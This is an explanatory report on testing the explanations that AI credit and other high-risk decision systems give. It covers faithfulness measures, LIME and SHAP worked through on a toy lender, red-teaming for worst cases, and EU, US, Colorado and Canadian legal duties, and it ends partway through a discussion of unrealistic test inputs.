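# Testing AI explanations of high-risk decisions before sale or deployment

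## What is an explanation layer, and what does red-teaming it involve?

An explanation layer is the part of an AI decision system that turns a model's output into reasons for people to read. For example, a bank might use a machine-learning model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default, and refuse anyone above a cut-off. A refused applicant can't tell from the estimate why they were refused, and a loan officer has little basis for deciding whether to trust it. So the bank adds a component that produces reasons, such as "short employment history" or "high balances on existing cards". Hospitals, employers and benefit agencies that use predictive models have the same problem.

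The company that builds or sells such a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. The same bank can be both. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the applicant. The decision-maker is the person who sees the AI's output and decides, such as a loan officer or a doctor. Some systems have no decision-maker because the cut-off alone determines the outcome.

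Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for people to follow directly. Explanation layers usually sit on models that nobody can read that way. Their explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or a further step produces the reasons after the output exists, so they need their own tests. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A system can reach the right decision and give a wrong account of how it got there, or the reverse.

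### From the application to the letter

The chain starts with data from the applicant's form and a credit bureau's file, either of which can contain a mistake. If the file still shows a debt that the applicant repaid years ago, the letter will be based on false information even if every later step works perfectly. Often only the applicant can spot the mistake, and only if the letter mentions that debt.

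Next, the model turns the data into a score, and the deployer turns the score into a decision. Ordinary model testing covers prediction errors, but the explanation can also be wrong at this step if something other than the score decided the case. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student-loan company Earnest describes a process in which fixed "knockout rules" could reject applicants at the early stages and in which, until 2018, underwriters could override the model. An explanation layer that works only from the score would give some of those applicants reasons based on the score when a rule or an employee had actually made the decision.

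The next step is to turn the score into reasons, which involves several choices. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this, and the bank later filed a patent application. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyze the procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The procedure first groups related inputs into factors that make sense to an applicant, so that several measures of credit history become one factor. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter.

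The reference profile and the method of division can each make the letter misleading. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a strong reference applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because a refused applicant wants to know where the application fell short of qualifying rather than how far it was from an excellent one.

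To follow their example about division, suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 of the joint 4 points to each factor in the pair, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use was a reporting error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by what each would change alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies whenever *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none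 of the penalty to either factor.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, examined auto lenders whose models in some cases used more than a thousand variables. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that the lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons gave accurate results, and that examiners told them to do so.

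The last step puts the reasons into a letter or onto a screen, and the failures here can be very simple. When Earnest's employees declined an application by hand, they picked reasons from a drop-down menu. The Attorney General's Office alleged that versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables that the company's models used, and that employees whose real reason was missing chose another one from the list. Earnest also deployed a model to generate reasons automatically. When it produced no specific reason, as sometimes happened, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without any insight into that model. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing in the $2.5 million settlement, which the office announced in July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. A test of the scoring model, or of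 the mathematics that ranks its inputs, would have missed the problems with the menu, so testing should cover whatever reaches the reader.

### Forms of explanation and their readers

Explanations come in three main forms. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down, for example, "Your short employment history lowered your score by 12 points, and your savings raised it by 5." The best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the attributions add up to the model's output.

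A counterfactual explanation lists changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision, without giving weights for the inputs. An example is "If your income had been twice as high, you would have received the loan."

The third form is text written by a language model: "I recommend refusal because the applicant changed jobs recently and existing repayments already take up much of the monthly income." When the same model also produced the recommendation, the text is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave its answer. A provider can also use a language model only to turn attribution scores into readable prose, which adds another step where errors can occur.

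For any of these forms, there may be no single correct explanation to test against. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou ran several counterfactual methods on the same refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the entry for a bank account, while another changed only the figure for other investments. Both explanations can be true of the model, but they would lead an applicant to do quite different things.

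Different readers need different things from an explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write that complex models are opaque to the people whom decisions affect, the practitioners who deploy the models and the regulators who oversee them. The decision subject needs to know what to correct, what to dispute and what to change before applying again. A decision-maker has the narrower and more urgent need to judge whether to rely on the AI's output in the case at hand. A persuasive explanation can encourage overreliance, which means accepting the output when it is wrong.

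An auditor, whether a regulator, an outside researcher or the deployer's own validation team, needs to compare explanations across cases. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are alike in everything except a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Both get the loan, but in one explanation the applicant's debts count heavily against them, while in the other the applicant's income earns generous credit. Neither applicant could detect this difference from their own letter, and a check on approval rates would not reveal it.

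### Faithful, understandable, not misleading

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a text generator that is trained on explanations written by people and then used to explain another model's decisions. The generator learns to write explanations that sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to how the model made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, since it can have legal consequences.

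Language models raise the same worry on a larger scale. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human approval may make self-explanations less faithful, and that most evaluations of them had looked at plausibility.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly in a complex model, so testers rely on stand-ins. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, a property generally called simulatability. If the letter gives short employment as the reason, someone who has read it should be better at guessing how the model treats a similar applicant with a longer record. Testers can also delete the inputs that the explanation names and measure how far the score moves, or keep only those inputs and check that the score stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove that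 two standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a statement that an explanation "scored well on faithfulness" is incomplete unless it names the measure.

The second property is whether the intended reader understands the explanation. Phillips and colleagues call such an explanation "meaningful" and treat this property as separate from accuracy and somewhat in tension with it. They give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and differently again to untrained friends. If a lender sends a refused applicant the correct attribution score for each of a thousand inputs, the explanation is faithful but nearly useless to that applicant. If the lender's model depended on the applicant's postcode but the letter reads "insufficient income", the explanation is easy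 to understand but false.

An explanation can be faithful and understandable and still mislead. Goethals and colleagues describe a bank that lends mostly to one demographic group without justification. A refused applicant from another group is told that double the income would have secured the loan. This may be true of the model, but the applicant concludes that income was the obstacle and never learns that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured the loan. Catching this kind of failure requires asking readers what they believe after reading the explanation and comparing their answers with the model's behaviour.

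### Searching for the worst case

Evaluators usually score the explanations for a sample of cases and report the average, which can hide poor results for some groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely explanation methods imitated the models they explained, using four datasets from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the justice system. For disadvantaged groups, the match was up to 21% worse than the average over everyone, so a provider that quoted only the average would have overstated how well the explanations matched the model for those groups.

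Red-teaming is testing by people who deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. There is little agreement beyond that. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that participants at a CSET workshop accepted that the practice involves adversarial testing but knew of no established best practices. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a concern that some exercises are done more for show than to reduce risk. A buyer therefore learns little from a provider's announcement that it has red-teamed its explanation layer, unless the provider also says what the testers tried and on which cases.

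Red-teaming an explanation layer means looking for the applicants whose explanations would be most wrong. Good places to look are refusals just short of the approval line, applicants with missing data, inputs that matter only in combination, and groups that are rare in the training data. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team tests whole systems, because a model is only one component of a product, and imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. For an explanation layer, such a user could be an applicant with an unusual work history who fills in the form honestly.

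There is also a statistical argument for searching. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) is about harmful model outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to misleading letters. Suppose a bad explanation layer misleads one applicant in 1,000 and an acceptable one misleads one in 2,000. A tester checks 520 random letters and finds nothing wrong. The bad layer had about a 59% chance of passing, and the acceptable layer about 77%. The clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the layer is bad by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence. Random checks work much better when failures are common. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, 138 clean letters halve the odds.

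A targeted search can be far more efficient than random checks. Kaur's illustration assumes that a search finds a failure 90% of the time in a bad system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single search that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the system is bad by a factor of nine. Matching that with random checks at the one-in-1,000 rate would take roughly 4,400 checks. The percentages are invented, and the result depends on the gap between them. If a search finds a failure 90% of the time in good and bad systems alike, finding nothing provides no evidence about which kind of system it is. A red team that wants to count finding nothing as evidence should therefore first show that its methods can find planted faults. A targeted search also doesn't show how common a failure is, so a random sample is still the right way to estimate that.

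Some of the failures that testers find will be honest mistakes, such as a menu of reasons that lacks an entry, and others will be deliberate. A provider can choose, among several technically correct explanations, the one that serves its own interests, or alter the data or the model so that the reasons look harmless. Doing this to make a discriminatory model look fair is called fairwashing. The applicant may receive the same misleading letter whether the failure was a mistake or deliberate, but the difference matters to the tester. A provider that has made an honest mistake will hand over its settings and logs and welcome the help, while one that is rigging its explanations has an incentive to learn what the test looks like and prepare for it.

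### A toy lender

With a real credit model, arguments about an explanation tend to stall because nobody can say exactly what the model did. A lender with a very small scoring rule avoids this. It asks three yes-or-no questions and records 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: does the applicant have a stable income?
- B: does the applicant have low debt?
- C: has the applicant lived at the same address for a long time?

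The rule is

Score = 20 + 30A + 20B + 10C + 20AB

and the lender approves any application that scores at least 60. Everyone starts with 20 points. The final term, 20AB, adds 20 points only for an applicant who has both a stable income and low debt, so the value of either one depends on the other, much like the paired risk factors in the Wells Fargo example.

One applicant has neither a stable income nor low debt but has lived at the same address for many years, so A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. The score is 30, and the lender refuses the loan.

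## What do laws require an explanation to do?

The toy lender has refused an applicant who has neither a stable income nor low debt. What it must tell the applicant depends on the jurisdiction. In the European Union, the applicant can ask how the lender, or the company that supplied the score, used their personal data to reach the result. In the United States, the lender must give its main reasons for refusing credit. Most of these legal duties imply a claim that a tester can check, such as "these were the main reasons for the refusal" or "a loan officer who reads this will interpret the score correctly", although legislators did not write them as test specifications.

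### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask a company what it does with their personal data. If the company makes fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether those words gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the argument on 27 February 2025, ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that people have this right.

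An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found CK's finances too weak. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it owed CK nothing beyond what it had already sent. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed in October 2019, finding that D&B's statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" was not enough for CK to understand how the score had come about.

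That ruling became final, but D&B sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it considered that D&B had already done enough, and CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then saw signs that D&B had explained a different result from the one behind the refusal, which would be a worse problem than vagueness. The information D&B had sent, including a score, showed that CK had very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated CK a bad risk for 10 euros a month.

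The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B had to disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also supply a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

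The Court of Justice instead said that the company must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to the person's data to get the result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The company must do this even if the system is complicated. The court based this duty on the purpose of the right to an explanation. People subject to fully automated decisions may state their view and contest the outcome, and the court reasoned that they cannot do either properly without knowing the reasons. Only evidence about readers can show whether explanations help people contest decisions.

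Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the duty, because the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's formula would therefore have failed as an explanation on its own, however faithful it was. The court requires an explanation to be both faithful to what was "actually applied" and understandable, so a high score on one cannot make up for failure on the other.

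The judgment also describes an explanation that the Vienna court could find sufficient for profiling of this kind, which is to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the toy lender could tell its refused applicant that a stable income would have raised the score from 30 to 60, enough for approval, while low debt alone would have raised it only to 50. A tester can check both statements by changing the inputs and running the model again. The judgment offers this as one acceptable approach, though, and leaves the Vienna court to decide whether it is enough in CK's case.

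D&B also had to account for the contradiction. If the assessment behind the refusal really differed from the result it had given CK, the explanation must cover the difference. A tester therefore needs to check that the explanation comes from the same model version, data and cut-off as the decision.

A company cannot use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. If it believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

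The Vienna court had worried that a company could send incorrect information without anyone finding out. The Court of Justice's judgment only partly resolves this concern. A false account of the procedure breaches the GDPR, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores, which would have helped CK detect a false account. When a company claims secrecy, CK has to rely on an authority or a court to compare the explanation with the model.

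### When one company scores and another decides

In CK's case, D&B produced the score and the phone operator refused the contract, so each could have said the other was responsible. The Court of Justice had addressed this problem on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

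The provider of a score can therefore owe the GDPR explanation directly to the applicant, even though another company sends the refusal. This depends partly on how often the lender's decisions follow the score, which testers can measure, though the ruling sets no percentage. If loan officers approve nearly everyone above the cut-off and refuse nearly everyone below it, the lender is probably drawing strongly on the score, even if its procedures require human judgment.

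The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, avoids much of this difficulty. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so it also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The duty falls on the lender, which is usually the deployer. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026 through their national laws, so the exact wording that binds a lender varies by country.

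The words "effects on the decision" suggest a test that compares the explanations for two files in which the score affected the decision differently, for example one where it determined the outcome and one where the loan officer overrode it. The explanations should differ accordingly. A general description of the model would fail this test because it would be the same for both files.

### The AI Act

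The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists stand-alone uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can be high-risk under a separate rule.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply complete, correct and clear instructions for use. Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's technical ability to give information that helps to explain its output. The words "where applicable" weaken the provision, since a system with no explanation layer doesn't obviously breach it. But a provider that describes its explanation layer in the instructions must describe it correctly. If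 the provider promises "the main reasons for each score" there, a tester can check whether the layer gives them.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The provider can leave some oversight measures to the deployer but must identify them before sale. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A good test would therefore give loan officers a set of cases in which the AI is sometimes wrong and count how often they reject the wrong outputs, with and without the explanation. Checking only for an on-screen warning would be a poor test, even though a warning might satisfy a narrow reading of the awareness requirement.

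A third provision, *Article 86*, gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation. On request, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and other laws can restrict it.

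Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It will therefore probably be used mainly in cases the GDPR doesn't cover because a person made the final decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't contain those words, but the Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the GDPR.

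The high-risk duties were to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted a postponement on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Under the European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

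The amending regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III but does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably gives nobody a right to an explanation yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states about the original proposal, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so no deployer is yet subject to Article 86. The adopted text has the same structure, so the reasoning still holds, though it is the Commission's interpretation and not a court's.

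The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. As worded, the exemption applies to the whole Act and to deployers as well as providers, so it seems to include Article 86. If a bank still uses an unchanged 2026 model in 2029, an applicant it refuses might have no right under that article. The GDPR and the consumer credit rules would still apply.

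### Refusing credit in the United States

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or when the applicant asks for them. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the requirement is meant to discourage discrimination, show consumers how they might improve their credit status, and let them correct mistakes when the lender acted on wrong information.

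The official commentary on Regulation B is unusually specific about faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. For example, if the age of a car counted heavily against a car loan, the lender must disclose that and may not substitute a more plausible reason, even if the applicant can't see what the car's age has to do with creditworthiness.

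The commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Such a letter can comply with US law but would probably not meet what the Court of Justice expects.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to either. In the toy lender's case, the two methods produce different letters. The only profile that scores exactly 60 has a stable income, high debt and a long stay at one address. Compared with that profile, the refused applicant lacks only a stable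 income, so the first letter gives one reason. The average applicant has less debt than the refused applicant, so the second letter also gives debt as a reason, although reducing the debt alone would not have secured the loan. Both methods are acceptable, so using one does not show that the letter will help the applicant.

The CFPB's 2022 circular stated that lenders using machine learning must still give specific reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible for some models. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that choosing reasons from the regulator's sample checklist is sufficient only if those reasons are specific and were the principal ones. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that reasons chosen from Earnest's drop-down menus fell short in the same way.

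On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the content of any of them. The agency's stated policy was now to avoid issuing guidance in general. A summary by the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

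The duty to give accurate, specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from either circular. Neither the statute nor the regulation makes an exception for complicated models. But lenders no longer have the regulator's clearest written statement that they must validate their explanation methods. A lender could now argue that it isn't required to do so, but it would still be liable if its reasons were wrong.

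American law requires less explanation outside lending. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers anyone who acts against a person on the basis of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. They must send the person a notice, which mainly identifies the agency that supplied the report and explains how to dispute errors in it. This helps when a repaid debt is still on file, but it doesn't oblige an employer to explain how a hiring model ranked the applicant.

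### Colorado and Canada

Colorado tried to fill that gap with its 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, which would have made deployers state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care, including how and to what degree the AI system contributed. Legislators first postponed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making, Senate Bill 26-189. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and still requires deployers to tell people what part the technology played in an adverse decision. Given these changes, deployers should check the statute in force before designing notices to meet it.

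OSFI, Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, treats explanations as part of risk management. In Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, it expects institutions to validate and monitor their models, including AI models and models bought from vendors, and to scrutinize riskier models more closely. They should also consider explainability. Institutions answer to OSFI for this, and the guideline doesn't give refused applicants a right to reasons. Under Quebec's private-sector privacy law, however, a business that makes a fully automated decision about someone must, on request, tell them the reasons and the principal factors that led to it.

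### The duties as testable claims

Most duties to give applicants reasons fall on deployers, but the provider often holds the model, the data and the method that produces the reasons. A bank that buys a scoring system is responsible for the reasons it sends applicants, even if it cannot inspect how the system generated them. It therefore needs either access to test the system itself or evidence from the provider that it can check. The table restates the main duties as claims that a tester could disprove.

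| Duty | Who owes it | Claim to test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company that makes the automated decision, including a score provider if the deployer draws strongly on the score | The explanation describes the procedure that produced this result, and the applicant can tell from it which personal data the company used |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender, usually as deployer | The applicant understands the explanation, and it correctly describes how the automated assessment affected the decision |
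| AI Act, Article 13 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Provider | Deployer staff who have read the instructions interpret outputs correctly, and the explanation layer does what the instructions promise |
| AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | Provider, with some measures for the deployer to carry out | People overseeing the system notice wrong outputs and override them |
| AI Act, Article 86 (probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027) | Deployer | The explanation correctly states what the AI contributed and what else determined the decision |
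| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, usually as deployer | Every reason in the letter is specific and was a principal reason, and no principal reason is missing |

None of these laws sets a specific test or pass mark for explanations. The AI Act comes closest. Article 9, postponed along with Articles 13 and 14, requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The provider chooses both, and the article does not require a metric for explanations. Technical standards might have filled this gap, but they were running late, which was one reason for the postponement. A provider could therefore choose a measure on which its explanations happen to do well, so a regulator or buyer should ask why it chose that measure as well as what the result was.

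## How can scores for each input be tested for accuracy?

The reasons given in a refusal letter, such as "income" and "debt", often come from feature-attribution scores. To check those scores, a tester changes the inputs, the model or the case and sees whether the scores fit what happens. The tester needs to know how LIME and SHAP calculate scores to choose a sensible test.

### How LIME and SHAP work

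Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs, and the coefficients become the scores. The user chooses how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, which determines how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum may not describe the model faithfully if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case.

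The choice of neighbourhood matters even for the toy lender. Its refused applicant scores 30, but would score 60 with a stable income, 50 with low debt, and 100 with both. If LIME gives almost all the weight to copies with a single change, it assigns 30 points to income and 20 to debt. Those figures are right for single changes, but they predict 80 instead of 100 for an applicant who has both. If LIME weights all the copies equally, it assigns 40 points to income and 30 to debt, and the fitted sum puts the applicant's own score at 25 instead of 30.

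SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the total using the Shapley value from game theory. In its simplest version, SHAP starts from a reference applicant and switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how far each switch moves the score. The size of a step can depend on which inputs have already switched, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The score for input i is:

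φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i.

Take a reference applicant with A = B = C = 1, who scores 100. The refused applicant has A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, so residence is the same for both and only the order of income and debt matters:

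- If income switches first, the score falls from 100 to 50, and debt then takes it from 50 to 30. Income accounts for −50 and debt for −20.
- If debt switches first, the score falls from 100 to 60, and income then takes it from 60 to 30. Debt accounts for −40 and income for −30.

The averages are −40 for income, −30 for debt and 0 for residence, which add up to the 70-point gap. A stable income alone would gain the applicant 30 points, not 40. The other 10 are income's half of the 20-point bonus that depends on both income and debt.

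These scores come from a single reference applicant, and another reference gives different ones:

| Reference | Its score | Income | Debt | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income, low debt, long residence | 100 | −40 | −30 | 0 |
| Stable income, low debt, short residence | 90 | −40 | −30 | +10 |
| Stable income, high debt, long residence | 60 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all eight possible applicants | 55 | −17.5 | −12.5 | +5 |

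The lender's rule is the same in every row, and each row adds up correctly to the refused applicant's 30 points. But debt is no longer given as a reason when the reference is exactly on the approval line, and it was also missing from one of the two letters that US rules would allow.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive type with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. But the proof applies only after someone has decided how to represent a "missing" input, so it gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

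Lundberg and Lee's definition fills in missing inputs with the average expected given the known inputs. Because this is hard to calculate, they offered a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent. The two versions can give different answers about whether an input matters at all. Suppose the toy lender also records home ownership, which its rule ignores, and that in its data all homeowners have a stable income and nobody else does. Home ownership then gets the same score as income under the original definition, because knowing one reveals the other. The shortcut gives it zero, but requires applying the lender's rule to homeowners without a stable income, who don't exist in the data.

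### Changing inputs and watching the output

The most direct test is to replace the inputs with reference values, starting with the top-ranked one, and measure how the model's output changes. With the first reference in the table, SHAP ranks the toy lender's inputs as income, debt, residence. Replacing them in that order raises the refused applicant's score from 30 to 60, then to 100, where it stays. In the reverse order, the score stays at 30 after the first replacement, then rises to 50 and 100. The score moves later, as it should for a worse ranking. A tester can also start from the reference applicant and restore the refused applicant's values one by one. Both versions detect explanations that highlight inputs the model barely uses.

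A stricter test checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The tester changes some inputs, adds up their scores to predict the change in output, and compares the prediction with what the model does. Here are SHAP, with the first reference, and the version of LIME that concentrates on single changes:

| Change to the application | Actual gain | SHAP's prediction | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
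| Stable income | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Low debt | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 70 | 70 | 50 |

A provider that chooses which changes to test can determine which method looks more accurate. If it tests only single changes, LIME has no error and SHAP is wrong by 10 points each time. If it tests all three changes, the average squared error is about 67 for SHAP and 133 for LIME.

The result also means little without a comparison. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) measured faithfulness on three artificial datasets and included scores assigned at random, which got between 0.56 and 0.65. On the non-linear dataset, SHAP got 0.62 and LIME 0.66, against 0.56 for random scores, and the margins of error overlapped. A provider could truthfully report a faithfulness of 0.62 for explanations that were hardly better than random.

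A test can also favour a method that works the same way as the test. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation replaces each input in turn and uses the change in output as that input's score. On a faithfulness measure that also replaces inputs and records the change, ablation averaged 0.81 to 0.94, depending on how accurate the models were, for cases that all the models had predicted correctly. Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from a sample of input combinations, averaged 0.28 to 0.57, and LIME averaged −0.08 to 0.28. Pereira and colleagues attribute ablation's near-perfect results to the logic it shares with the measure. On a second measure, which removes inputs cumulatively in order of importance, the three methods scored almost the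 same.

### Unrealistic cases, and retraining as a remedy

Replacing inputs one at a time can produce applicants who could not exist. If the tester gives a 22-year-old the reference applicant's 20 years of credit history without changing the age, the model has to score someone unlike anyone in its training data. The output may change sharply because the combination is unrealistic, and such a change is weak evidence of how much credit history mattered in the original decision.

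Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary photographs. When they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new model trained on images with 90% of the pixels blanked out reached 63.53% accuracy. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, so the original model's drop in accuracy came largely from testing it on images unlike any it had seen in training.

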